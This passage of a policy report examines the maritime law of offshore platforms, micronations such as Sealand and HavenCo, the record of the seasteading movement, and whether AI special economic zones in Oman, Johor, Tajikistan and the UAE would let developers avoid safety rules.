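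| 300 miles, fixed | Coastal state if on its shelf; otherwise probably the state that authorised it | Same | Same | Same |
| 300 miles, ship | Flag state; any state's warship on an Article 110 ground | Flag state | Flag state | No state has a general power, but the flag state can withdraw its flag |

In every position, the residents' home states can also tax their own nationals if their laws provide for it.

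*At five miles* from shore, calling the platform a ship gains the company very little. A floating home that stays in one place is not in innocent passage, so the coastal state can apply its planning and employment laws, send the police or tow the platform away. The state could also grant the platform its own rules, which would make the platform a special economic zone on water.

*At 100 miles*, the difference between a ship and a platform matters most. In 1997 Guinea seized the *Saiga*, a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, for breaking customs law by selling fuel to fishing boats in Guinea's economic zone. Two years later the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled that Guinea could apply its customs law to artificial islands and installations in the zone, but not to the rest of it. Guinea could therefore have charged duty on the same fuel if it had been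 sold from a fixed platform in the same spot. The tribunal also rejected Guinea's argument that it could disregard the tanker's flag because the ship had no genuine link to Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

The company therefore has a strong reason to call its platform a ship, and the convention does not define the word. The company has a good argument if the platform sailed to the site and could leave next week. A barge that has been moored there for ten years, with apartments and a permanent cable to shore, looks much more like an installation. The US Supreme Court considered a related question in *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach* (2013). It decided that a floating house without an engine or steering was not a "vessel" under US law, because nothing about its design would lead a reasonable observer to think it was meant to carry people or goods across water.

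The data centre would weaken the company's case and give the coastal state another way to control the platform. If the platform counts as an installation, the coastal state also has jurisdiction over the cable that serves it. Even a true ship would need some state's consent to bring a cable ashore. Where the convention assigns a right to neither the coastal state nor other states, Article 59 calls for a fair balance between their interests and those of the international community, which would not reassure a lender.

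*At 300 miles*, the company would have to check that no other coast was nearer and that the continental shelf did not extend that far. Most of the open ocean is thousands of metres deep, so in practice the platform would float and need a flag. If the company built a fixed tower on a shallow seamount outside every state's shelf, it would be unclear under the convention which state had jurisdiction. The state that authorised the tower would have the best claim, followed by the home states of its owners.

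This is the most freedom from coastal states that the law offers, but it is expensive. A supply ship travelling at 12 knots would take 25 hours to reach the settlement from the nearest coast. The company would still answer to one government, the flag state, which could change its shipping law or cancel the registration.

### Founders whom governments stopped

In the 1960s two groups tried to found countries on Triumph and Long Reefs, about four and a half miles off Florida and outside the three-mile territorial sea that the United States then claimed. Louis Ray and his building company wanted to dredge the seabed to make a 20-acre island for a resort, according to the Southern District of Florida's *United States v. Ray* (1965), an early ruling in the case. The island was to become the Grand Capri Republic. A rival company planned a country called Atlantis, Isle of Gold, with a government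 palace, a congress and a stamp department, and thought the reefs could be worth a billion dollars.

The American government did not claim to own the reefs. The trial judge stopped both projects because neither had the permit that US law required for structures on the continental shelf, but refused to treat the building work as a trespass. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further in *United States of America v. Louis M. Ray* (1970). It held that the United States had exclusive rights to explore the shelf and use its natural resources, including the coral, and could protect those rights without owning anything. Witnesses had convinced the court that dredging was smothering the coral. The judges added that the country obviously had an interest in preventing a new sovereign nation from forming so close to Florida.

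The Fifth Circuit did not decide what would happen if a structure did not interfere with American rights over the shelf. Article 60 has since settled most of that question by giving a coastal state control over artificial islands in its economic zone, without requiring proof that the builder is damaging anything.

Italy used more force against a 400-square-metre platform that the engineer Giorgio Rosa built about seven miles off Rimini, just outside Italy's territorial sea at the time. In 1968 he declared it the Republic of Rose Island, with Esperanto as its official language. Italian police occupied the platform within months, and the navy blew it up in early 1969. That year, Italy's highest administrative court upheld the government's order against it.

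The Republic of Minerva's remote site did not protect it. Michael Oliver, a property developer from Nevada, and his backers shipped in sand to raise part of the Minerva Reefs, far south-west of Tonga, above high tide. They declared independence in January 1972. That June, Tonga's king claimed the reefs, and a Tongan expedition took down the republic's flag. Neighbouring governments supported Tonga. States had not yet agreed on 200-mile zones, so the founders had a better legal argument than they would have today. But they could not defend the reef against even a small kingdom.

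### How Sealand survived

Sealand has lasted much longer. It occupies Roughs Tower, a British anti-aircraft platform from the Second World War on two concrete legs about seven miles off Felixstowe. Roy Bates, a former army major and pirate radio broadcaster, took it over in 1967, and his crew fought off a rival station's boarding parties with petrol bombs. That September he declared it a principality with himself as prince.

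British officials considered evicting Bates and offered him £5,000 to leave, but he asked for £90,000. The Royal Marines were on standby to occupy the tower once he left, and the plan failed when the press found out. In May 1968, his son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a ship servicing a nearby buoy. Prosecutors charged father and son under the Firearms Act, but the court dismissed the case that October because the tower lay outside the three-mile limit.

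Grimmelmann shows that the ruling concerned only the reach of the Firearms Act, although Sealand's supporters often describe it as a ruling that the tower was independent. The judge accepted that Parliament could make it a crime for a British subject to misuse a gun in Istanbul or Buenos Aires, but found that the Act did not reach that far. Parliament could have passed a new law the following week. Instead, officials met in November and concluded that Bates was "doing no actual harm" and that nothing justified force or special legislation. They mostly left him alone after that.

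Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 miles in 1987, which put Sealand well inside it. Sealand says the change did not affect it because it was already a state. Britain has never accepted this but has not forced a confrontation. When the platform caught fire in 2006, an air force helicopter took the only man on board to hospital, and the rescue services decided not to bill Sealand.

### Could a settlement at sea count as a state?

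The usual test of statehood, from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. In 1978, the Administrative Court of Cologne considered whether Sealand was a state. Alexander Achenbach, a businessman who acted as Sealand's foreign minister, wanted to give up his German citizenship on the ground that he was now a Sealander. The court held that Sealand was not a state and that he was still German.

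The court gave two main reasons. It held that a man-made platform was not part of the earth's surface, so it could not be territory. It also held that Sealand's citizens did not live together as a community, because they had acquired their nationality while continuing to pursue their own interests elsewhere. Grimmelmann finds the first reason at least a little odd, since people had lived on the tower for decades and it is hard to see why soil should matter more than concrete. The second is much stronger. The court accepted that 30 to 40 people lived on Sealand permanently, but the real number was almost always four or fewer.

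A settlement of 200 permanent residents would have a stronger claim to a permanent population, and it could certainly organise a government, but territory would still be a problem. Within 200 miles of a coast, another state has exclusive jurisdiction over any artificial island. Further out, a floating settlement would need a flag to protect it from boarding, but flying one would be evidence that it was under another state's authority. If it took the flag down to show its independence, it could look like a stateless ship.

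International lawyers disagree about whether recognition by other governments creates a state or only acknowledges one that already exists. Either way, a settlement needs recognition in practice, because its passports are useless if border guards reject them and it cannot join the United Nations without the votes of existing members.

Sealand has looked for recognition in small official acts. Soon after the Cologne ruling, Achenbach's lawyer and two other men seized the platform. Bates retook it in a helicopter raid and held the lawyer for weeks. Germany sent an embassy official to check on the prisoner. Sealand presents the visit as diplomacy between states, but a government can visit a detained citizen without recognising the place that holds him as a state. In *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Grimmelmann calls such claims "gotcha" recognition,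 since the governments concerned generally deny that they meant to recognise anything.

### The data haven that HavenCo promised

In 2000 the company HavenCo tried to build a business on Sealand's legal ambiguity. Its founders, the programmers Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, had met at a cryptography conference on the Caribbean island of Anguilla. They wanted to create a *data haven*, a place with good computers and laws that put very few limits on their use. The term had started as a warning in the 1970s, when officials feared that companies would move personal records to countries with weak privacy rules. Libertarian programmers later adopted it as a goal. Hastings had already tried to do this in Anguilla, where pornography and gambling were illegal and a court could shut a company down.

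HavenCo planned to rent server space on Sealand to customers who wanted to keep their data away from their own governments. It expected many of them to be companies storing records out of reach of a court order. It banned spam, hacking, child pornography and the laundering of drug money, but otherwise promised very little regulation. Armed guards would protect the servers, which would be kept in rooms full of nitrogen that nobody could enter without breathing equipment. If one country cut the network connection, links to others would take over, with a satellite as backup.

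The founders predicted that annual revenue might reach $65 million by the end of the third year. They hoped to list the company on the stock market at a value of $500 million, which would leave three insiders with almost $50 million each. Wired put Sealand on its cover, and newspapers around the world repeated the company's claims without much checking.

HavenCo's business plan was more cautious about the law. In the worst case, the company would accept British jurisdiction and carry on as an ordinary British hosting company. HavenCo thought the Bates family were unlikely to break their contract, because the company would by then be occupying the island.

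### What HavenCo actually hosted

Lackey gave a very different account at a hackers' conference in 2003, after leaving the company. He said that HavenCo had attracted about ten customers, most of them gambling sites, and that the nitrogen was a myth. Visitors could not see the server rooms in the south tower, he said, because there was almost nothing in them.

The connections were poor too. The company that provided the fibre-optic link to England went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which caused a two-month outage. The satellite backup was about as fast as a good home connection of the time. When attackers flooded the network with traffic, customers could be offline for days. Lackey estimated that the service cost ten times as much as a comparable one on land. The cheapest plan was $750 a month.

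HavenCo had also promised the Bates family large payments, assuming it would soon make large profits. The two sides put off the problem until late 2001, when an adviser to the family began to interfere in technical decisions and worry about Sealand's reputation. Lackey responded by secretly adding new services.

The decisive argument came in 2002, when a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, wanted to stream films from DVDs he had bought legally, to one customer at a time for each disc. An American court had already ruled against a similar music service. Sealand could have passed a law making the business legal, which was supposedly the advantage of having its own government. But the family feared that the United States would pressure Britain, which would then pressure Sealand, so they turned Tan down. Lackey complained that HavenCo ended up with more restrictions than an American internet provider.

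That November the family agreed to take over the company and repay its debts. According to Lackey, they broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept computers he had left on the platform. He said they owed him $220,000 and that Sealand had in effect nationalised HavenCo. Michael Bates disputes this and says he too put a great deal of time and effort into the company for almost no return. By 2007 HavenCo's terms banned copyright infringement, libel and any pornography illegal in the European Union. Its website went offline in 2008.

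### Why did HavenCo fail?

HavenCo failed even though no government raided it or cut its cable. One reason was that storing data on a foreign server protected customers much less than they had hoped. Suppose an American firm keeps its email on Sealand and a judge in New York orders the firm to produce it. The judge has no power over the server, but the firm's managers are in New York, can retrieve the messages, and may go to jail if they refuse. To escape the order, the firm would also have to move its people and business out of the court's reach.

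HavenCo's customers also needed to get paid. Gambling companies had to set up a legal entity in a country where they wanted to take payments, and they usually rented servers there too. Many other customers found cheaper hosting than Sealand's. American hosts would carry speech that was illegal in parts of Europe, and European hosts would carry gambling that was illegal in America. The Tibetan government in exile, the only client that HavenCo publicly confirmed, later moved its website to a company in Arkansas. People willing to break the law outright could use free file-sharing services or stolen accounts.

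Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed "not from too much law, but too little". The founders distrusted every government, but they needed international law to protect Sealand from Britain, and Sealand's law to protect them from the Bates family. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (2011), he concludes that they took law too much for granted. Sealand had no independent judges who could hear Lackey's complaint, and the Bates family, which owed him money, was also the government.

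The missing institutions explain how Lackey lost HavenCo better than they explain why it was worth so little by then. With ten customers, high prices and a connection that could fail for weeks, HavenCo would have struggled even under a good commercial court. But a more successful business would have been in more danger without those institutions, because the Bates family would have had more to gain by seizing it and Britain would have had more reason to stop ignoring Sealand.

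## What has the seasteading movement planned and built?

HavenCo moved into an existing wartime platform, while the Seasteading Institute set out to design new ones. Eighteen years later, the movement has produced many designs and a few floating houses, but no self-governing settlement.

### Designs for the high seas

Wayne Gramlich read about Oceania, an earlier plan for a country at sea, and thought its overheads made it hopeless, so he posted a smaller, cheaper proposal online. It used plastic bottles to keep platforms afloat, according to O'Brien (2018). Patri Friedman found the proposal, learned that Gramlich lived a few miles away, and wrote a book with him. The Seasteading Institute's *The History of TSI* says three of their readers took the idea to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Thiel gave $500,000, Friedman left his job at Google, and the institute opened on 15 April 2008.

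Deep Sea News (2008) reported that the founders planned a prototype in San Francisco Bay by 2010, but they never built it. The institute instead paid for a study of ClubStead, a floating resort for 270 people about 100 miles off San Diego. Aubault, Sitler-Roddier and colleagues presented the study, *Feasibility and Design of the ClubStead*, at an engineering conference in 2010. They started from the *semi-submersible*, an oil platform whose deck stands on columns high above the waves. The design had four columns and a deck 120 metres square. Cables from towers above the columns supported the outer parts of the deck, as on a cable-stayed bridge, so the design needed less steel. Thrusters would hold the platform in place, so it would need no anchor and could move away from a storm.

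The engineers simulated the worst storm expected at the site in a century. The wave crests stayed at least 1.8 metres below the deck, slightly more than the 1.5-metre safety margin, and the platform tilted by less than six degrees. In everyday weather, the platform would be as steady as a good cruise liner at least 90 per cent of the time. But the worst spot on the edge of the deck would move enough to make most people seasick for the equivalent of about 20 days a year. The team had not yet tested a scale model or calculated how well the cables and joints would withstand years of waves.

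The institute put the cost at $95.3 million, or about $2,800 per square metre, in *We have a final cost estimate for ClubStead!* It noted that this was less per square metre than houses in San Francisco, but that the figure left out some assembly and deployment costs. One reader pointed out that the price of a house includes the land under it, and that a platform costs far more to run. Another thought that anyone who put $100 million into a floating hotel would run it as a hotel, with stricter rules than a county in New Hampshire and no social experiments.

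The institute could not easily start with something smaller. Hoogendoorn's *Seasteading Engineering Report Part 1* (2011) says that every proven way of living on the open ocean costs $100 million or more, and that small vessels are comfortable only in calm seas. Steel platforms typically last 20 to 25 years, so owners have to recover their money quickly. Beyond the 200-mile limit, the water may be so deep that anchoring is too expensive, and the trip to land takes about ten hours. Hoogendoorn also noted that a large hull undermines Friedman's idea that residents could tow their homes away from a bad government, because they can't detach one flat from a ship.

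Blueseed, a company started by former employees of the institute, planned to use a cruise ship instead of building a new structure. The ship would stay in international waters near Silicon Valley, and foreign entrepreneurs could work aboard without American visas. The company raised some early funding but never got a ship.

### The move to sheltered water

The institute then began planning for calmer water. It hired DeltaSync, a Dutch engineering firm, to design a village of concrete platforms, each 50 metres on a side and carrying three-storey buildings. Reason reported that the first platforms would sit in the Gulf of Fonseca, between El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua, until the builders had more experience.

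The Seasteading Institute estimated that a platform for 20 to 30 residents would cost about $15 million, or $5,400 per square metre. For an 11-platform village with 225 to 300 residents, PanAm Post (2014) gave a total of $167 million and Global Construction Review (2014) gave about $180 million. Even the lower total is more than $550,000 per resident. The platform's price per square metre was nearly twice ClubStead's, even though a harbour is a much easier place to build. The two estimates covered different things, but the gap suggests that the ClubStead figure was optimistic.

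In sheltered water, the village would not need an expensive floating breakwater, and residents could reach a hospital or an airport in minutes. The institute hoped that a coastal state would allow "substantial political independence" in return for economic and environmental benefits. But the founders now needed a government's consent, which they had hoped to avoid by going to sea.

### French Polynesia says yes, then no

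French Polynesia, a French territory with its own elected government, had calm lagoons and was interested in floating land because rising seas threaten its low islands. In January 2017 its housing minister signed a memorandum with the institute in San Francisco, Reuters reported. According to Reason, they agreed to study whether the project was feasible and to prepare a "special governing framework" for a floating island inside a special economic zone. The institute also had to show that the island would help the economy and would not harm the sea, and the government did not promise to allow construction.

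The institute's supporters formed a company, Blue Frontiers, to develop the island. PMI's *Making Waves* describes a plan for 7,500 square metres and up to 300 residents by 2020, or 25 square metres each, including any shared space. The boating site itBoat put the cost at $10 million to $50 million, a wide range that suggests nobody had settled on a design.

Blue Frontiers considered four sites. Opposition spread quickly once people heard that it had chosen the Atimaono lagoon in the south of Tahiti, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2018). In February 2018, with territorial elections due in April, President Édouard Fritch addressed a public meeting near the lagoon, and his party ruled out floating islands there, as RNZ's *Tahiti's ruling party cooling over floating island project* (2018) reported. Days later the government said that the memorandum was not a legal document and had expired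 at the end of 2017 anyway. Joe Quirk, the managing director of Blue Frontiers, replied that the memorandum had not needed renewing because the institute had finished the required studies.

Blue Frontiers kept talking to officials and tried to raise money with its own cryptocurrency, Varyon. An early sale brought in about $600,000. The company then decided a full launch was too risky and refunded the buyers, according to RNZ.

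The Seasteading Institute's *Active Projects* blames a small minority who spread misinformation to discredit Fritch, and adds that a crash in cryptocurrency prices did not help. It also points out that Fritch easily won re-election. But his party had rejected the lagoon site before the vote, so his victory is weak evidence of whether voters wanted the island. The developers also had much weaker protection than Próspera's developers, who had a statute and a stability agreement. Fritch's government could abandon the memorandum without penalty.

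### A cabin off Phuket

The next project had no host government. In early 2019 the company Ocean Builders placed a small cabin on a floating steel column off Phuket, Thailand. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, lists it as the first single-family seastead. Chad Elwartowski, an American who had made money from bitcoin, moved in with his Thai partner, Nadia Summergirl. They said the cabin was about 13 nautical miles out, just beyond Thailand's territorial sea. Ocean Builders planned to sell more like it.

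The Thai navy called the cabin a threat to national sovereignty, and the authorities accused Elwartowski and Summergirl of an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple had already left the cabin when the navy boarded it in April. They fled the country, and the navy towed the cabin to shore.

Elwartowski said that he and Summergirl were only volunteers who had agreed to live in the cabin and had no plans for a new country. The extra mile offshore did not help them much, because a coastal state also controls artificial structures in its economic zone. British officials had left Roy Bates alone on Sealand because he was doing no real harm. Thai officials acted before Ocean Builders had sold 20 more cabins, without waiting to see what the new residents would do.

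### The Satoshi

Elwartowski and two colleagues from Ocean Builders, Rüdiger Koch and Grant Romundt, tried again in Panama, this time with a ship and after consulting the government. In October 2020, when the pandemic had made cruise ships cheap, they bought the 245-metre *Pacific Dawn*, which had more than 700 cabins, for about $9.5 million. They renamed it *Satoshi*, after the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin, and planned to anchor it near Panama City as a home for people who worked online. Buyers would own their cabins and could pay in cryptocurrency.

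The ship cost a tenth of what ClubStead would have and could house far more people. But a cruise ship is expensive to keep even at anchor, because it needs fuel, a qualified crew and regular inspections. Panama also insisted on treating it as a ship rather than as floating housing. The owners could not discharge its treated sewage where they planned to anchor, so the ship would have had to sail out to sea every few weeks, with everyone on board, to empty its tanks.

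The owners cancelled the project in December 2020, about two months after the purchase, because they could not find an insurer willing to cover a cruise ship as a permanent residence. They first tried to sell the *Satoshi* for scrap, but a British cruise line eventually bought it and put it back into service in 2022 as the *Ambience*. The ship was therefore still insurable and seaworthy. Insurers had refused to cover an unfamiliar use of it by owners with no record of running ships.

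### What exists in 2026

Ocean Builders stayed in Panama and now makes SeaPods, rounded houses that stand above the water on a single column. They float off the Caribbean coast, in Panamanian waters and under Panamanian law. One of the first tipped over and partly sank in September 2022, around the time of its public launch. Koch later spent 120 days in a capsule beneath another pod, which Guinness World Records recognised in January 2025 as the longest anyone had lived underwater at normal air pressure. Early prices for the pods started at about $300,000, though the company describes them as affordable luxury.

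The other entries on the institute's list are mostly plans. ArkPad, a naval construction company in the Philippines, is building a floating house at Boracay and wants to add a resort. The founders of Atlas Island began in 2021 and have about 400 online members. They intend to start with ordinary boats in a marina and work up in five stages to a floating city-state. Freedom Haven's promoters want to settle 5,000 to 10,000 people in the Bay of Bengal by 2037, outside any country's exclusive economic zone. They chose the high seas because governments have shut down seasteads closer to shore, though a settlement there would still need to register under a country's flag.

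The best evidence that people can live comfortably at sea comes from outside the movement. *The World*, a ship with 165 private homes, has sailed since 2002, and its residents own it together. They are very rich, and they chose to sail under the flag of the Bahamas rather than seek independence. In 2009 the institute started Ephemerisle, a much cheaper gathering of houseboats and home-made rafts in the river delta east of San Francisco. The institute gave it up a year later because of the cost of insurance, and participants have since run it themselves for about a week each summer.

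Computing is a small part of these plans. Atlantis Sea Colony, which designs underwater habitats, includes data centres in a long list of possible uses. The largest new project is SLAB, a seastead that came to light in November 2026 when Palmer Luckey, the founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus and a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, wrote about it. He said it was older and "way cooler" than the "new floating AI datacenter project" that news outlets were about to call it. According to Fox and Lion's *Palmer Luckey reveals SLAB seastead for U.S. industry* (2026), Luckey wants SLAB to last 1,000 years, cost less than land, and free industries such as oil refining, metal processing and medical research from state and local laws. He said that he and some friends had funded it in 2017 at a valuation of $1 billion, which does not mean it had $1 billion to spend, and that it "still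 has a long way to go".

Dent (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says his SLAB seastead is ‘way cooler’*, described SLAB as a "lawless city state". But Luckey himself said he wants to escape state and local rules and to make America stronger, and he did not mention escaping federal law. A few miles off the American coast, state authority mostly ends but federal authority continues. A SLAB there would be closer to an offshore industrial zone than to the independent communities Friedman had in mind.

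Elizabeth Nolan Brown similarly argues in Reason's *Should data centers go seasteading?* (2026) that a data centre at sea would not count as a seastead, because the company running it would remain under the laws of its own country.

### The movement and its critics

The institute presents its record as steady progress. It says it has brought together hundreds of engineers, lawyers and builders, who have produced dozens of research papers and more than a dozen active projects. It regards French Polynesia as a political accident that won the movement new supporters. The claim of progress is partly right, since engineers now know much more about what a seastead would cost than they did in 2008. But several of the projects the institute counts as active have built nothing, and some of the dates on its list have passed.

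Academic critics doubt the movement's aims as well as its results. *Atlas Swam* (2012), by Philip Steinberg, Elizabeth Nyman and Mauro Caraccioli, examines how seasteaders imagine the ocean as an open frontier while their plans still depend on investors and the existing system of states. *Adventure Capitalism* (2022), by the historian Raymond Craib, traces the movement back to Michael Oliver's Republic of Minerva and similar schemes, and argues that their founders repeatedly treated places with inhabitants and histories as if they had neither. The geographer Isabelle Simpson and Mimi Sheller have studied how cryptocurrency investors try to use islands to escape the state.

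Craib's criticism fits Tahiti well, where Blue Frontiers wanted a deep, sheltered lagoon that the people living beside it already considered theirs. It applies less to ClubStead, which would have had no neighbours for 100 miles. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, objects that the institute now promotes floating cities as a refuge from rising seas although only the wealthy could afford them. The institute's own figures support this. At more than $550,000 per resident, the DeltaSync village was far beyond the means of most people whose homes are at risk of flooding. Prices have shown little sign of falling after 18 years, though defenders can answer that new technologies often start out expensive.

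### What could a richer sponsor fix?

Engineering problems made seasteads expensive, but no project failed because engineers thought it couldn't be built. Oil companies have kept crews on large platforms in rough seas for decades. A richer sponsor could pay for the model tests that ClubStead never had and for a hull big enough to prevent seasickness.

ClubStead and Blueseed stopped for lack of money, though the sums involved were modest by the technology industry's standards. Thiel started the institute with $500,000. In May 2026 he led a $140 million investment in Panthalassa, which plans floating data centres powered by waves, according to Fortune (2026). That investment would have covered ClubStead's published cost estimate.

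*Insurance* is partly a money problem. An owner who can afford to lose a ship does not need to insure it against sinking. Governments require cover for harm to others, such as oil spills, and for wreck removal, but the main treaties accept a bank guarantee instead of a policy. A wealthy company could provide one and hire a barge to take away the sewage, but Elwartowski and his colleagues had spent much of their money on the ship.

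*Local politics* is harder to fix with money. A sponsor could offer more jobs, pay for a school or buy a less contested site, and some governments would accept. But wealth can make neighbours more suspicious, and an agreement that a president signs to win investment can become a liability before the next election, as it did in Tahiti and Honduras.

The navy ended the Thai project by force, and no private sponsor could have fought it off. A richer owner might have slowed Thailand down by registering the cabin as a ship and hiring lawyers. But a company with a large platform could lose hundreds of millions of dollars if a coastal state acted against it, far more than the couple lost with their one small cabin.

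The movement has struggled from the start with how far from shore to build. Each move closer made seasteads cheaper and more comfortable but gave a government more power over them. Money helps most with this choice, because a rich sponsor could afford to build on the high seas, where it would answer mainly to a flag state. It would then have to persuade skilled people to live ten hours from land, and it would need ports willing to supply them.

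## What do existing zones offer AI companies?

Governments on land are competing for AI companies' business, so a company that wants a site with special terms does not have to go to sea. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) reports that the Saudi technology minister, Abdullah Alswaha, went to Silicon Valley in September to attract companies with computing capacity, Saudi capital and access to markets. The kingdom plans more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity.

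Offers to AI companies are of four kinds:

- *Tax and ownership perks* make a project cheaper. A company pays less tax, imports its equipment duty-free, or owns the whole business without a local partner.
- *Faster permits* mean that a company can finish its building and connect the power sooner. The building and safety standards usually stay the same.
- *Exemptions from substantive rules* remove a duty or a ban. A developer might no longer have to test a model before releasing it, for example.
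- *A different legal system* changes who writes the rules and who judges disputes. It may contain fewer duties than national law, or more.

Most self-described AI zones offer neither an exemption from safety rules nor a different legal system. Either might free a developer from those rules, but a tax holiday or a quick building permit cannot.

| Place or proposal | Main offer | Position in late 2026 |
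|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Special Zone, Oman | Tax and ownership perks, faster permits | Legally established; construction due to start in late 2027 |
| Area AI, Tajikistan | Partnerships and investment, with no exemptions named at the launch | Launched in 2025 |
| Johor–Singapore zone, Malaysia | Tax perks, faster permits, cheap land and power | Operating |
| Financial centres of Dubai and Abu Dhabi | Different civil and commercial law, with their own courts | Operating |
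| Financial centre of Astana, Kazakhstan | The same, but national law fills the gaps | Operating |
| Gelephu, Bhutan | A different legal system, borrowed mostly from Singapore | In early development |
| Global AI Hub Law, Saudi Arabia | Foreign law for data stored in the kingdom | Draft |
| Freedom cities, United States | Exemptions from federal rules, perhaps a different legal system | Campaign, with no known bill |
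| OpenAI's AI economic zones, United States | Tax perks, faster permits | Proposal |
| SANDBOX Act, United States | Temporary exemptions from federal rules | Bill, with no known progress since its introduction |

### Oman's AI zone

Sultan Haitham bin Tarik created Oman's AI zone on 30 April 2026 with *Royal Decree 50/2026 Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Special Zone* (2026), which has only four articles. Article I places the zone on a site in the governorate of Muscat. The public authority that supervises Oman's zones appoints the operator under Article II, in coordination with the communications ministry. Article III gives projects the incentives in the country's general zones law, and Article IV brings the decree into force the day after its publication. None of the articles covers how a company may train, test or release a model.

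Under Oman's *Royal Decree 38/2025* (2025), foreigners may own a company outright and take their profits abroad freely. The company pays no income tax for ten years, and the finance minister can renew the exemption twice for activities "of a special nature", for a total of 30 years. It can import servers and chips without paying customs duty. The state may not nationalise the company, and may seize its property only after a court ruling, except to collect tax debts. The authority has five working days to decide on a foreign worker's permit, and if it misses the deadline, the worker gets the permit automatically.

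Some of these perks have limits. The tax holiday excludes companies that provide telecommunication services, so a cloud company would want to know in advance how officials would classify it. The quick work permits don't exempt companies in the zone from Oman's *Omanisation* rules, which reserve certain jobs for citizens, according to Decree's *The Artificial Intelligence Special Zone in Muscat* (2026), a post on a website about Omani law. These rules bar companies from hiring foreign software engineers. If Reef Labs, the hypothetical company that went to Roatán, moved to Muscat with ten foreign researchers, and officials classed them as software engineers, it could not employ any of them there. Even Próspera's quota, which required nine in ten workers to be Honduran, would have let it hire a few.

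Under Article 2 of the zones law, the most important provision for safety rules, all Omani law applies in a zone unless the zones law or the decree that created the zone contains a special provision. The sultan could therefore have put an exemption for AI developers into Decree 50/2026, but did not. Article 26 offers one possible route to an exemption, because it lets the Council of Ministers grant a "strategic project" further "advantages, incentives, and facilities" that no existing law provides. But the English version of that clause omits the word "exemptions", which the law uses in similar lists elsewhere, so the clause would be a weak basis for lifting a safety rule.

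Oman does have a place with its own legal system, but built it for finance. According to Decree, the new International Financial Centre of Oman has its own courts and is a "totally independent legal jurisdiction" where Omani law does not apply. If it follows Dubai's example, Omani criminal law will still apply there. AI firms get a tax holiday but remain under ordinary Omani law.

The AI zone is also small, covering about 104,000 square metres, or roughly 15 football pitches, according to Oman Observer's *Artificial Intelligence Special Zone in Muscat to drive digital economy* (2026). MEA Tech Watch's *Oman’s first AI special economic zone targets $275 million in investment* reports that the zone's developer, Afouq Investment and Development United, expects about $275 million of investment over three phases and plans to start building in the last quarter of 2027. Afouq has talked to Microsoft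 and IBM, but neither has committed.

Supporters of the zone don't expect it to produce frontier models. *From hydrocarbons to algorithms* (2026), a commentary in the Oman Observer, argues that a small economy will earn more by using AI in its existing industries. Cameras on a date-packing line could raise the share of fruit good enough to export by a few percentage points, and software could predict when a gas plant needs repairs. A factory owner who wants such systems needs reliable suppliers and trained technicians, and wouldn't benefit from an exemption from rules on dangerous models.

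### Johor and Tajikistan

In January 2025, Malaysia and Singapore launched a joint zone in the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore. Malaysia taxes some new investments there at 5 per cent for up to 15 years, and AI is one of the qualifying fields. But the main attractions for a data centre are space and cheap electricity, which Singapore lacks. Ang (2025), in *Malaysia’s Johor launches 7,300-acre innovation sandbox*, gives the price of industrial power as 13.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Johor and 23.9 cents in Singapore. At those prices, a data centre drawing a steady 100 megawatts would save about $91 million a year on electricity by being in Johor.

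This has attracted more than $7 billion from 11 international operators, including Microsoft, to StepEast, one data-centre hub in the zone. That is over 25 times what Oman's developer hopes to raise for its whole zone.

StepEast lies inside Ibrahim Technopolis, a 7,300-acre development that its promoters call Asia's largest "innovation sandbox". Regulators normally use *sandbox* for a scheme that lets a company test a product under relaxed rules while officials watch. According to Ang, the development offers shared facilities, infrastructure and faster investment, and the only border rules that change are those on travel between Johor and Singapore. A data-centre operator in Johor is still subject to Malaysian law.

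Tajikistan claims to have the world's first special AI zone. Asia-Plus' *Tajikistan launches Area AI* (2025) reproduces the organisers' press release from a conference in Dushanbe. A consortium of companies and research institutions manages the zone. Its members include the Tajik company zypl.ai and partners from the United States, India and the Gulf. The industry ministry has also signed memoranda with two American AI companies, Scale AI and Perplexity, but these may commit the parties to little, as French Polynesia's memorandum with the seasteaders did.

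The organisers also want Area AI to promote "global self-regulation mechanisms". This could mean that AI companies write their own rules without state involvement, which would make the zone very relevant to a developer trying to avoid supervision, but it could equally mean a voluntary code of ethics. The organisers did not name any Tajik law that companies in the zone would be exempt from, so for now a developer would have no stated exemption to rely on in a dispute with an official in Dushanbe.

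### Dubai and Abu Dhabi

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) offer much more legal independence. They are among the few zones with their own civil law and courts.

ADGM applies English common law directly, along with a set of English statutes, under regulations it adopted in 2015. DIFC wrote its own codes and uses English law only when neither those codes nor other relevant legal systems cover a question. English law in ADGM is therefore "constantly updated" (Gibson Dunn, 2023). For example, if a hospital in Leeds sued an AI developer for negligence and the UK Supreme Court ruled that developers owe hospitals a duty to test their models, that duty would normally become part of ADGM's law without anyone in Abu Dhabi having to act. ADGM can override it with its own legislation, but a company that registers there has still chosen one of the world's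 most developed systems for making people pay for harm.

The financial centres also have much less independence than Honduras gave Próspera. The Honduran law listed the few national laws that applied in a zone and excluded the rest. Under Article 3 of the United Arab Emirates' *Federal Law No. (8) of 2004 on Financial Free Zones* (2004), however, all federal law applies except civil and commercial law. DIFC Courts mention criminal law as the main federal law that still applies, but the wording of Article 3 covers more than that. If the federal government, citing public safety, required a licence to train very large models, the requirement would probably count as neither civil nor commercial law, and would then bind companies in either centre as soon as it took effect.

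Two other articles would help a government that wanted to control AI. Article 5 forbids the financial centres from doing anything that breaches a treaty the country has joined "or will adhere" to, so any AI treaty it joins later would bind them. Article 7 gives federal officials the right to inspect. The United Arab Emirates' *Executive Regulations of Federal Law of 2004 Regarding Financial Free Zones* (2007) add that federal anti-terrorism law applies.

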